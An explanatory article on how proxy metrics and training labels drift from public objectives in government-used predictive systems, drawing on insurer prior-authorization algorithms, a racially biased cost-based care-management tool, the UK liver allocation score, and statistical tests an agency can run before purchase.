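# Proxy metrics and public purpose in government-deployed AI

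## How a measurable target comes to stand in for a program's purpose

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that an organization uses in place of a goal it cannot measure directly. Schools report test scores because learning is hard to measure, and police forces report arrests for much the same reason. A government agency that adopts an AI system must choose a proxy, since software cannot work toward "necessary care" or "public safety" until someone expresses that goal as a number. A program's public objective is the purpose stated in its law or founding documents. Proxy drift is a widening gap between the proxy and that objective once people or systems use the proxy to guide decisions.

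Many of the best-documented cases come from American health insurance. Medicare is the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. In Medicare Advantage, the alternative, private companies contract with the government to run health plans for people who choose them. Medicaid, which the states and the federal government fund together, covers people with low incomes. Prior authorization is a payer's review of whether it will cover a treatment before the patient gets it. Insurers are now using AI in these reviews. According to Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, this could get patients treated sooner but has also led to reports of inappropriate denials.

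### From the statute to the invoice

Under Medicaid's founding statute, states help people who cannot afford necessary medical services. For years, Vermont's Medicaid program used EviCore, a vendor owned by the insurer Cigna, to review requests for advanced heart and radiology scans. In an investigation, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum obtained the slides from a 2019 meeting between EviCore and the state, and interviewed former employees about EviCore's software and contracts. The interviews concern the company's clients in general, so only the slides are direct evidence about Vermont.

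Whether care is necessary is a judgment about one patient, but the slides reported rates and counts. Denials had ranged from 6.1% of requests in one three-month period to almost 15% in another. Radiology requests had fallen by 16%, to 3,629, and cardiology requests by 38% in a little over a year. An EviCore executive told Kansas legislators that doctors make fewer inappropriate requests once they know someone is watching. Doctors told ProPublica that the reviews wear them down until they stop making legitimate ones. The number of requests falls in both cases, so part of the program's purpose is already lost when someone chooses the measured goal.

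This can happen even without a savings target. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in local government, describes councils that express the gains from AI as hours saved and have no standard measure of its good or bad effects. It is reasonable to track hours saved, but that figure doesn't show whether residents got the right decisions.

The label is the recorded outcome that developers train a predictive model to predict. Former employees said that EviCore's algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval, such as 75% or 95%. The chance that a reviewer will approve a scan differs from the chance that the patient needs it. If the label is the record of past approvals, as the score suggests, the model learns the reviewers' habits, including their mistakes, and a test of its accuracy counts a copied mistake as a correct prediction.

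A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value at which it triggers an action. EviCore's software approves requests that score above the threshold and sends the rest to nurses and doctors, though only a doctor can deny one. A request that scores 80% is approved automatically if the threshold is 75%, but goes to a reviewer and may be denied if the threshold is 95%. Five former employees said that the company could adjust this setting, which some insiders call "the dial", to send more requests to review and so produce more denials. Cigna responded that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, and that the teams who develop them work separately from the reviewers. Both accounts could be true, because software that can only approve requests still affects the denial rate through the ones it leaves for humans.

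Payment is the last link. Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate for reviewing requests. Others sign what the company calls risk contracts, under which EviCore takes over responsibility for the claims: if an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore keeps the cost below that, it pockets the difference or splits it with the insurer. Under such a contract a scan that a patient needed and a scan that she didn't need add the same amount to the margin when neither takes place. A flat fee removes that direct reward, though not all of the pressure, because a client who sees no savings has little reason to renew. (Traditional Medicare now has a relative of the risk contract in WISeR, a pilot that began in January 2026 and pays vendors a share of the spending they avert, though not, as the digital-rights group EFF notes, for denials reversed on appeal.)

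A Vermont spokesperson said that EviCore had helped the state make sound decisions and that denying service was never a goal. The contract ended when the state later stopped requiring prior authorization for advanced imaging. The slides contain nothing that could show whether Vermonters went without scans they needed.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists met this problem well before AI. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he stated this as a law: "any observed statistical regularity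 will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". His encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes this as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier and broader than Goodhart's original sentence, which is about a relationship that had really held and so does not cover a measure that never tracked its goal. In *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (1999), Steele stresses that the regularities Goodhart meant are genuine but depend on the institutions of the period when the data were collected.

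Campbell's law, named for the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that relying on a measure can damage the program as well as the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a version in which heavier use of a social indicator in decisions exposes it to more "corruption pressures" and makes it more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". An agency might tolerate an unreliable statistic, but a damaged service is worse, and the statistic may well look excellent while the service deteriorates.

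Calling these sentences "laws" overstates what they offer. None of them explains how the collapse happens, or gives a way to predict how much pressure a given proxy will withstand or for how long.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant try to supply the missing explanation. In their model, a regulator has a true goal, G, but can observe only a proxy, M. The regulator picks a cutoff for M and accepts everything above it. They describe four ways the link between M and G can then fail, and these often occur together.

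Regressional Goodhart, the mildest form, requires only noise in the metric. If M equals G plus random error, selecting the highest values of M also tends to select cases with large positive errors. Suppose that a health agency sends nurses to the patients with the highest scores for medical need, and that true need and error follow independent bell curves of equal width. A patient who scores 10 points above average will then be, on average, only 5 points above average in need. The agency still does far better than it would by picking names at random. Only a perfect metric avoids this effect entirely, and how much it matters depends on the errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which errors have heavier tails, meaning that enormous errors are less rare, and stricter selection eventually stops helping or, in the worst case, lowers the expected value of the goal. A few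 patients with wildly wrong records could then fill the top of the nurses' list.

In extremal Goodhart, selecting for high scores on a metric leads to cases where the metric no longer tracks its purpose, as can happen with essay-grading software. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) found such software in use in at least 22 US states. The software mainly scores features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, which presumably go along with good writing in ordinary pupils' essays. But computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words also scores well.

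Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher whose pupils sit two tests, with results that usually rise and fall together. If the teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores may go up on both tests, but the training changes one of the causes of that correlation, so a pupil's mark on one test becomes a poorer guide to their mark on the other. Nobody has cheated, and the pupils may be no worse off, but it would be a mistake to interpret the scores as if the training had not happened.

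Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. In the 2000s, the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky, citing research by Bevan and Hood, report that some hospitals responded by canceling scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, keeping patients waiting outside in queues of ambulances, and putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but when researchers asked the patients, the figure was 69%. This is a strong example of Campbell's law because the canceled operations were a real loss to people whom the target did not cover.

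Among adversarial cases, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish those in which the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. They call these cobra effects, after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. A contract that pays a vendor according to the metric fits this category because the agency offers the reward.

### Wrong, worn out or merely inaccurate

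People say "Goodhart's law" of almost any algorithm that disappoints, and this muddles problems with different remedies. If the purpose, the label and the prediction could all sit on one scale, the total error in a single case would split into two parts:

purpose − prediction = (purpose − label) + (label − prediction)

The right-hand bracket is prediction error, the gap between the model's prediction and the label it is meant to predict. More data or a better model may reduce it. When a vendor reports accuracy on past cases, the figure measures only this error.

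The label a model is trained to predict can differ from the program's purpose from the start, without anyone gaming it. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who looked for the items in medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy were among the strongest predictors, which makes no medical sense. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, been tested and received the billing code for a stroke, rather than who had had one, so the model was largely finding people who use a lot of health care. An agency that uses past cost as a stand-in for medical need runs the same risk, and a more accurate model would only reproduce the label's error more closely.

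A proxy can also start out sound and become unreliable. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, suppose that a statistician fits a model to honest historical data and then publishes it. The people it scores next want a high prediction and can alter their data at some cost. In the simplest version, where the cost grows with the square of the alteration, a person shifts each input by β/c, where β is the model's weight on that input and c sets the cost of changing it. The shift inflates the prediction by β²/c. Doubling an input's weight therefore doubles the manipulation and quadruples the distortion, so the inputs the model weights most heavily tend to distort its predictions most.

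In theory, a statistician who knows what it costs people to manipulate their data can calculate the resulting inflation in advance and subtract it from every prediction. People would still alter their data, at real expense, just to avoid falling behind. I doubt many agencies could make this correction, because they would need to know what it costs a clinic to reword a request, and that cost varies between clinics.

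### Who is optimizing, and who can see it

Pressure on a proxy can come from several places at once, beginning with training. Developers build a model by searching for the parameters that minimize a cost function, so, as Thomas and Uminsky point out, a measure is the target by definition.

The vendor also optimizes for the measured target. Former EviCore employees told ProPublica that the company sometimes adjusted its algorithm without clients' knowledge when savings looked too small to justify a contract. Similarly, according to work by Wu cited in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), when a safety regulation comes down to one specific test, such as one with a crash-test dummy, companies without strong internal alignment overwhelmingly design for the test and neglect the wider aim.

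The agency's role is easier to overlook because the agency is supposed to do the checking. Goodhart notes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may tolerate manipulation that lets them claim success. An official who has promised savings, for example, is unlikely to welcome evidence that they came from the wrong patients.

Finally, the people and providers whom the system judges can adapt to the measure, as English hospitals did when they rearranged their patients. A doctor's office that fills in EviCore's online request can learn which answers get a scan approved. "Gaming" is a slightly unfair name for this, since the office may be doing it for a patient who needs the scan.

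How much of this an official can observe depends on who runs the system. When an agency builds its own, its staff choose the label and the threshold and can look up both. When it buys one, the vendor may treat the model as proprietary, and the agency sees only what the contract obliges the vendor to report. Officials see least when a private plan administers a public benefit, because the plan may hire its own vendor, leaving the government with no direct contract with the company that makes the decisions. The government can still audit the plan. In 2018 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, audited the insurer Health Care Service Corporation, which had hired EviCore to review prior authorizations. According to ProPublica, the auditors found that EviCore had played a role in inappropriate denials for 30 patients because it had not kept its cancer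 guidelines up to date. EviCore retrained its staff.

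## Choosing what the system should predict

An agency that writes the specification for a predictive system, or reviews it before signing, can choose the label before anyone trains a model. The official first writes the public objective as a sentence about people, such as "extra nursing goes to the patients whose health it will improve most". "Reduce avoidable spending" would not do, because it leaves out the effect on people. The official then lists the recorded outcomes that might stand in for the objective, such as next year's bills, emergency visits, diagnoses, blood tests and deaths. For each one, the official asks who is missing from the record and what else affects the number. Counts of emergency visits, for instance, leave out people who stay at home when they are ill, and the counts rise when patients have no family doctor to call.

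Records need this questioning because, as the stroke study showed, they reflect who was tested and billed as well as who was ill. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that a variable can also measure its subject very well and still be the wrong target, which is why the sentence about people has to come before the list of variables. The same diagnosis code may mean different things at different hospitals, so an agency that buys a system proven elsewhere should ask the same questions about its own records.

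### Predicted cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems use software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, commercial tools of this type score roughly 200 million people a year in the United States, and government agencies use similar ones.

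Outsiders seldom see how such a tool works. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the scores, inputs and label of a tool in daily use, along with the patients' later health records. Two of the four researchers, Obermeyer and Mullainathan, also did the stroke study described above. The data came from a single large academic hospital and covered primary care patients under risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All had insurance, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare.

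The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. Two assumptions connected the label, medical spending, to the program's objective of enrolling the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the developer assumed that patients with the greatest needs would have the highest spending.

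To check the second assumption, the researchers compared Black and white patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which do not rely on counting diagnoses, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

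The tool did, however, accurately predict the cost of care, which was its label. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and the figures were similarly close among the highest scores. An auditor who checked only whether the predictions were accurate would have passed the tool.

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. The gap appears only in comparisons of equally sick patients. Across the whole sample, the average Black patient cost more than the average white patient, $8,442 against $7,540, but was also a good deal sicker, and the extra spending was too small for the extra illness.

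Obermeyer and colleagues could not divide the $1,801 gap among its causes. Even insured patients may lack transport to a clinic or time off work. Trust matters too, and they cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors and found that those with Black doctors took up more preventive care. The exact mix of causes hardly matters for the choice of label, because cost depends on access to care and leaves out treatment that patients needed but never got.

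To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a correction at the program's threshold. They took the white patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. Among those selected automatically for extra help, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure measures the size of the gap. It does not forecast the results of a better tool, because the swaps relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no software could know when it scored them.

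### The same patients under three labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested the effect of changing only the label. They trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. None used race. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for in the remaining third of the data.

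| Label the model learned | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An agency that wants to forecast its budget should predict total cost, as the first column shows. But according to the evidence the researchers cite, care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, and it raises spending on primary care. Total cost is a mediocre label for care management even in money terms, because the model trained on avoidable cost found more of the avoidable spending. The chronic-conditions model captured only half a percentage point less of the avoidable costs than the total-cost model, and it nearly doubled the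 share of Black patients. Someone comparing the three models on predictive performance alone could have considered them nearly equivalent.

Counting chronic conditions may also understate Black patients' needs, though by less than cost does. The count includes only diagnosed conditions, and Black patients in this sample had fewer outpatient visits than white patients despite being sicker.

Doctors could enroll patients whom the tool had not selected automatically, but their decisions did very little to correct the error caused by the label. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that a random draw of patients with the same scores would have given, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

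When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index of predicted health and predicted cost, leaving everything else unchanged, and this cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The national result makes it unlikely that the bias was peculiar to one hospital, but the dollar amounts and percentages in the original study come only from that hospital. Neither dataset shows how a cost label performs for Medicaid patients or people with no insurance, whose access to care may differ more.

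### When more data makes a flawed label worse

Sometimes no better label exists. For example, nobody records every crime, so tools that estimate a defendant's risk to the public learn from arrests. A developer may then add more predictors, assuming that useful ones will help and useless ones will do no harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this assumption can fail when the label has a systematic error.

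Their leading example is about policing, and a version with small numbers shows how it works. Ann and Bea each had two arrests last year. In Ann's district the police catch half of all offenses, and in Bea's they catch a quarter, so Ann committed four offenses and Bea eight. The average in both districts is six, and suppose that everyone moves halfway back toward the average the next year. Then:

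| | Ann (heavily policed) | Bea (lightly policed) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offenses last year | 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 | 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 |
| Offenses next year | (4 + 6) ÷ 2 = 5 | (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7 |
| Arrests next year | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |

A model that knows only past arrests gives the two women the same score. When the district is added, the model correctly predicts more arrests for Ann. A judge who uses the score to decide whom to detain will then treat Ann as the riskier of the two, although she will commit fewer offenses. Adding the district therefore makes the detention decision worse, even though it improves the prediction of arrests.

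In general, whether a new predictor helps depends on its links to the label and to the true outcome among people who are alike on everything already in the model. If one link is positive and the other negative, or if the predictor has no link to the true outcome, leaving it out gives better predictions of the true outcome. The proof concerns squared error and assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with the new predictor. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, more information generally helps.

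A model trained on actual offenses would use district to rank Bea above Ann, correctly. District can also help a model trained on arrests. If the average in Ann's district were 12 offenses, she would commit eight next year and Bea seven, and adding district would put the two in the right order. Whether to include it therefore depends on how much crime goes unrecorded in each place, which the agency doesn't know. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had the same problem with 25,918 real felony cases from a large US county. They had to simulate the true offenses, and whether location helped or hurt depended on the relationship they assumed between neighborhood and crime.

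Health records allow a firmer test because they contain a measure of need as well as cost. The researchers used the dataset released by Obermeyer's team, a synthetic imitation of the original patient data, to train two models to predict cost. One used all 150 available predictors. The other used 128, all about current health, and omitted past spending and demographic details such as age, sex and race. The researchers counted how many patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year each model would have enrolled. At every program size, the smaller model would have enrolled more of these patients and more Black patients.

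An agency that cannot replace a cost label can still limit the damage by removing predictors that are more informative about spending than about illness. It should also be careful about comparing bids on accuracy, since adding predictors will usually raise a score measured against the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small subset of people, which can show which predictors help even if the subset is too small to train a model. The next section covers statistical tests of a proxy.

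### A liver score designed inside the public service

Financial motives might explain the American result, since health systems and insurers have their own reasons to care about cost. The UK's system for allocating donated livers is a useful comparison because the public transplant service designed the score itself, and no vendor earned more when one patient received a liver instead of another. *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, an NHS Blood and Transplant slide presentation for hospital staff, credits the design to the service's statisticians and a working group of its Liver Advisory Group.

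Since March 2018 the service has offered most livers donated after brain death to named adults across the country. Before then, it matched them by region. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected results as more years of life from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The designers chose the measure carefully. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review article, describes a simulation that compared allocation by need, by utility and by "transplant benefit", meaning the net years of life gained. Allocating by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most life-years across the population.

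The resulting Transplant Benefit Score is a subtraction:

benefit = expected survival with a transplant − expected survival without one

The system counts survival only up to five years. According to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organizations, the designers used a five-year follow-up because they lacked longer-term data, and this underestimates the benefit for younger people. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 with. The younger patient gains 32 years and the older one 11. With a five-year cap, the younger patient's gain becomes two years and the older one's four, so the older patient ranks higher. Among patients likely to survive five years after the operation, the counted survival with a transplant is nearly the same, so their ranking depends mostly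 on who would die soonest without one.

Some people would defend that result, since a patient with a year to live has a strong claim at any age. But the stated aim was life-years, and how many of them counted depended on the available follow-up data.

The size of the effect on younger patients is harder to determine. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* repeats a liver specialist's remark to the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 cannot score high enough for priority, however ill they are. PSC Support quotes modeling that predicted more benefit for older patients, including some not ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for the list, than for many younger patients with urgent disease. Yet in the service's figures for 2018–19, people aged 17 to 39 made up 17% of registrations and received 16% of the livers. Those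 figures do not adjust for severity of illness, and some of these patients probably received livers through routes that do not use the score, such as the super-urgent route. Still, the figures suggest that the score favored older patients much more strongly than the overall distribution of transplants did.

Cancer patients fared worse. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper for the service's advisory group, reports that people with hepatocellular carcinoma, a common liver cancer, were 21% of the list but received 12% of the transplants. The five-year horizon disadvantaged them through the second term in the benefit calculation, survival without a transplant. The vast majority of patients had died, received a liver or left the list within two years, so there were few later deaths from which to estimate that survival. If the estimate is too optimistic, subtracting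 it leaves too little benefit and the patient drops down the ranking.

The service's statisticians tried 14 versions of the score on the same 559 donors and 1,194 registrations. The versions differed in, for example, which years of patient records supplied the baseline for survival. The share of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first ranged from 2% to 24%, while estimated deaths and removals from the list due to worsening illness ranged only from 42 to 52. As with the three labels in the American study, the choice of version greatly changed who was selected but had little effect on the overall result.

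The paper rejects versions that gave cancer patients too few livers, or a larger share of livers than their share of the list. The version that a working group of the Liver Advisory Group recommended replaced the unreliable survival curves with ones based on published research, and would give cancer patients about 15% of transplants. It also produced about 5% fewer estimated life-years than the simulation of the existing scheme. The choice rested on a judgment about fairness that was not part of the score. Because cancer patients tend to be older, the recommended version would also reduce the share of livers going to people under 50, who made up a third of the list, from 29% to 24%.

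The service updated the score in October 2022, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. In May 2023, after discussion in its monitoring committee, it gave hospital inpatient status zero weight for patients without cancer, although that factor was a statistically significant predictor. In April 2025 the patient organizations were still asking whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

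Despite these problems, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and survival after transplant did not fall. Later results are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since it began, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, over a period that includes the pandemic.

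Survival also doesn't measure patients' quality of life while they wait. One patient told the organizations about waiting more than three years and being too ill by the second year to do anything but nap on the sofa. The score counts such years as full years of life without a transplant, so patients who are expected to survive them get lower priority.

A formal review of the scheme has since proposed a different measure. PSC Support's *NLOS* response of September 2025 describes the draft recommendations: a score based on need that includes quality of life, no use of age as an unadjusted variable, and a way for patients to appeal their priority. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. It welcomed the proposals but was alarmed that some changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than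 five years. In the meantime, it wants individual hospitals to keep control of livers donated after circulatory death. The current score does not cover these livers, and doctors have used them to shorten the wait for some patients whom the score ranks low.

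## Testing the target before the system is bought

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It is 1 when plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The coefficient covers everyone a system scores, but a program acts only on the people past its threshold. A proxy can correlate well with the public objective overall and still be a poor guide among those people, so officials need evidence about that group before signing a contract.

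### What happens past the threshold

Suppose that a health program enrolls the 2% of patients with the highest scores. Scores and true need both follow bell curves (normal distributions), and they correlate at 0.5. In standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, the enrolled patients' scores average 2.42 above the mean. Their need averages half that:

0.5 × 2.42 = 1.21

If the program could rank patients by need itself, the average need of those enrolled would be 2.42. With this score, only about one in six enrolled patients are among the neediest 2%, and about one in twelve need less help than the average person. Among those enrolled, the correlation between score and need drops to about 0.19 because their scores are all high and differ little, so the score is a weak basis for deciding whom a nurse should call first. Stricter selection would still raise average need, to 1.33 if the program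 took only the top 1%.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that this reassuring result depends on the bell curve. Most of its theorems assume that the discrepancy between a measure and its goal is independent of the goal. When discrepancy and goal both follow bell curves, the correlation between measure and goal among top scorers shrinks toward zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. When the discrepancy has a heavy enough tail, that correlation can become negative.

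One of their examples has a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors that follow a power law, under which large errors become rare much more slowly than under a bell curve. In terms of the health program, patients with need g who score above a high cutoff m have an average score of

m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

where β, which must be above 3, sets how quickly large errors become rarer. Take β = 3.5 and a cutoff of 4, which nobody can reach without an error of at least 3. Past the cutoff, the patients with the greatest need (g = 1) score 6.0 on average, and those with no need (g = 0) score 6.7. Patients with no need have to have a larger error to get past the cutoff, and under a power law, the larger the minimum error, the further beyond it the actual error tends to be.

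At this cutoff, the neediest patients are still about twice as likely to be selected as those with no need. At a cutoff of 100, they are only about 3% more likely. Selection is then almost random, and the average need of the people selected is close to that of the whole population.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective a program should be when errors have heavy tails. The share selected should not fall below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. At a correlation of 0.99, that limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. At 0.5, the formula gives more than 100%, which would rule out any selection, although selection at that correlation works tolerably well when errors follow a bell curve. An agency that doesn't know how heavy the tails of its errors are therefore can't use the formula to decide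 whether a system passes.

If extreme need is more common than extreme error, the highest scores are an excellent guide to need. Harm can also begin only at levels of selection too extreme to matter. In one example with a nearly perfect measure, the correlation turned negative only when selection reached about one case in four million.

The assumption of independence is harder to accept, because in the care-management study the error in the cost label differed between Black and white patients. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the size of extreme errors depends on the goal, the average value of the goal among selected cases can fall without limit as selection tightens, even if the errors average zero at every level of the goal. They don't settle how to estimate the tail of the error distribution from a sample. For an agency, the theorems are mainly a reason to examine the top-scoring cases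 directly.

### Measuring the goal itself

The first test is to find out the truth about a sample of people, using a method too expensive to use on everyone. For a care program, clinicians who have not seen the scores could read full medical records, talk to patients and judge who would benefit from a nurse. Public agencies often have to do something similar anyway. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Ads* that a tax authority learns what someone owes by auditing them, and a city learns about a restaurant's violations by inspecting it. An agency can miss new tax shelters if it checks only the cases it already suspects, but exploring too widely wastes resources. They also warn agencies against buying off-the-shelf methods developed for settings such as online advertising, where feedback is fast and the objective is simpler.

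A sample drawn heavily from patients above and just below the threshold, and lightly from the rest, makes better use of this effort than a simple random sample. The results can then be weighted to represent everyone. The patients just below the threshold matter because a small change in it would bring them in. A simple random sample of 1,000 patients would include only about 20 from the top 2%. If a fifth of those 20 turned out not to need the program, the margin of error on that figure would be about 18 percentage points. With 300 patients from the top 2%, it would be about 5 points.

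The agency can then compare measured need with the score across the whole population, near the threshold and within each subgroup. When it compares subgroups, it should look at people with equal scores, which is how the error in the cost label was found.

Buyers can do some of this work from documents. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) lists 11 questions for a buyer or developer, including whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs and whether developers measured it the same way in every group. The researchers applied the list to four models that predict whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. All four predict hospital use, which, like cost, depends partly on access to care. Other researchers had validated the models in several hospital systems and countries, but no study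 had compared their performance for Black and white patients.

Another of the 11 questions is whether users might interpret the same output differently for different groups. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants, some with an estimated risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. An agency could run a test like this at little cost with its own staff and a set of written cases.

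### Simulating harder selection

A program's budget may shrink, or an official may raise the threshold, so the agency should also check how the score performs under stricter selection. It ranks the sample by score and calculates average measured need among the top 20%, the top 10% and so on. The bell-curve case provides a benchmark, here in standard deviations above the mean and with a correlation of 0.5:

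| Share selected | Average score | Average need |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.03 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 1.21 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 |

If measured need levels off or falls as selection tightens, large errors may be accumulating among the highest scores, and reviewers should check those records individually. A few duplicated bills are easy to fix, but a whole class of patients with high scores and little need suggests that the label is wrong. A dip at the very top may also be due to chance, because that figure is based on the fewest patients. Averaging several proxies with independent errors reduces ordinary noise, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that a single heavy-tailed proxy makes the average heavy-tailed too.

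### Screening rival labels

The agency can repeat these comparisons for every candidate label using the same sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a first screen that requires the candidate labels but no separate measure of need. The idea is that if a label picks out the same kind of patient in two groups, a model should need about as much data to learn one group as the other.

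The method starts with a small sample with equal numbers from each group. For each group and label, the researchers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it, on increasing numbers of records. They use the change in reconstruction error to estimate how much data the group needs. The estimate is logarithmic, so a difference of 1 between two groups means one needs twice as much data.

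Gulamali and colleagues tried AEquity on public data from the care-management study, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the total. Among patients classed as high-risk by total cost, AEquity measured a difference of 0.47 between Black and white patients (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), which meant that one group required about 39% more data. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero (−0.04 to 0.16). This result matched the original study, where that label had also looked best, but the researchers knew the answer beforehand. Among low-risk patients, some difference remained under every label.

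Using data from a federal health survey, Gulamali and colleagues compared deaths over different follow-up periods. The difference between Black and white participants was 1.00 for deaths within one year and 0.60 for deaths within five, so they preferred the longer period. Neither figure can be compared with the 0.47 that counted against total cost, because that value comes from a different task. AEquity can rank the labels available for a single task, but it has no passing score.

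AEquity would not detect a label that is equally wrong for both groups, and a difference it does detect may reflect a real difference in their illnesses, so the expensive sample is still necessary. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot confirm the cause of a difference, and that replacing a distorted label takes expert time and money.

An auditor who checks only the gap in accuracy between groups can miss a fall in accuracy for both. The chest X-ray experiments used AEquity to decide which patients' data to collect, and the gap between Black and white patients narrowed for every diagnosis in the main test. For lung consolidation it narrowed by 29%, but accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for white patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

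### When people respond to the score

All these tests use records from before the system existed, and the system may change the behavior that produces the records. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated recommendation software whose users come to prefer whatever it shows them, and evaluated it with a test that underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 settings, test results and true user satisfaction correlated at 0.8. Yet the setting with the best test result scored 986 for true satisfaction, while the best available setting scored 56,539.

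People also change their behavior deliberately. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of a Colombian program in which local officials learned the eligibility formula. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

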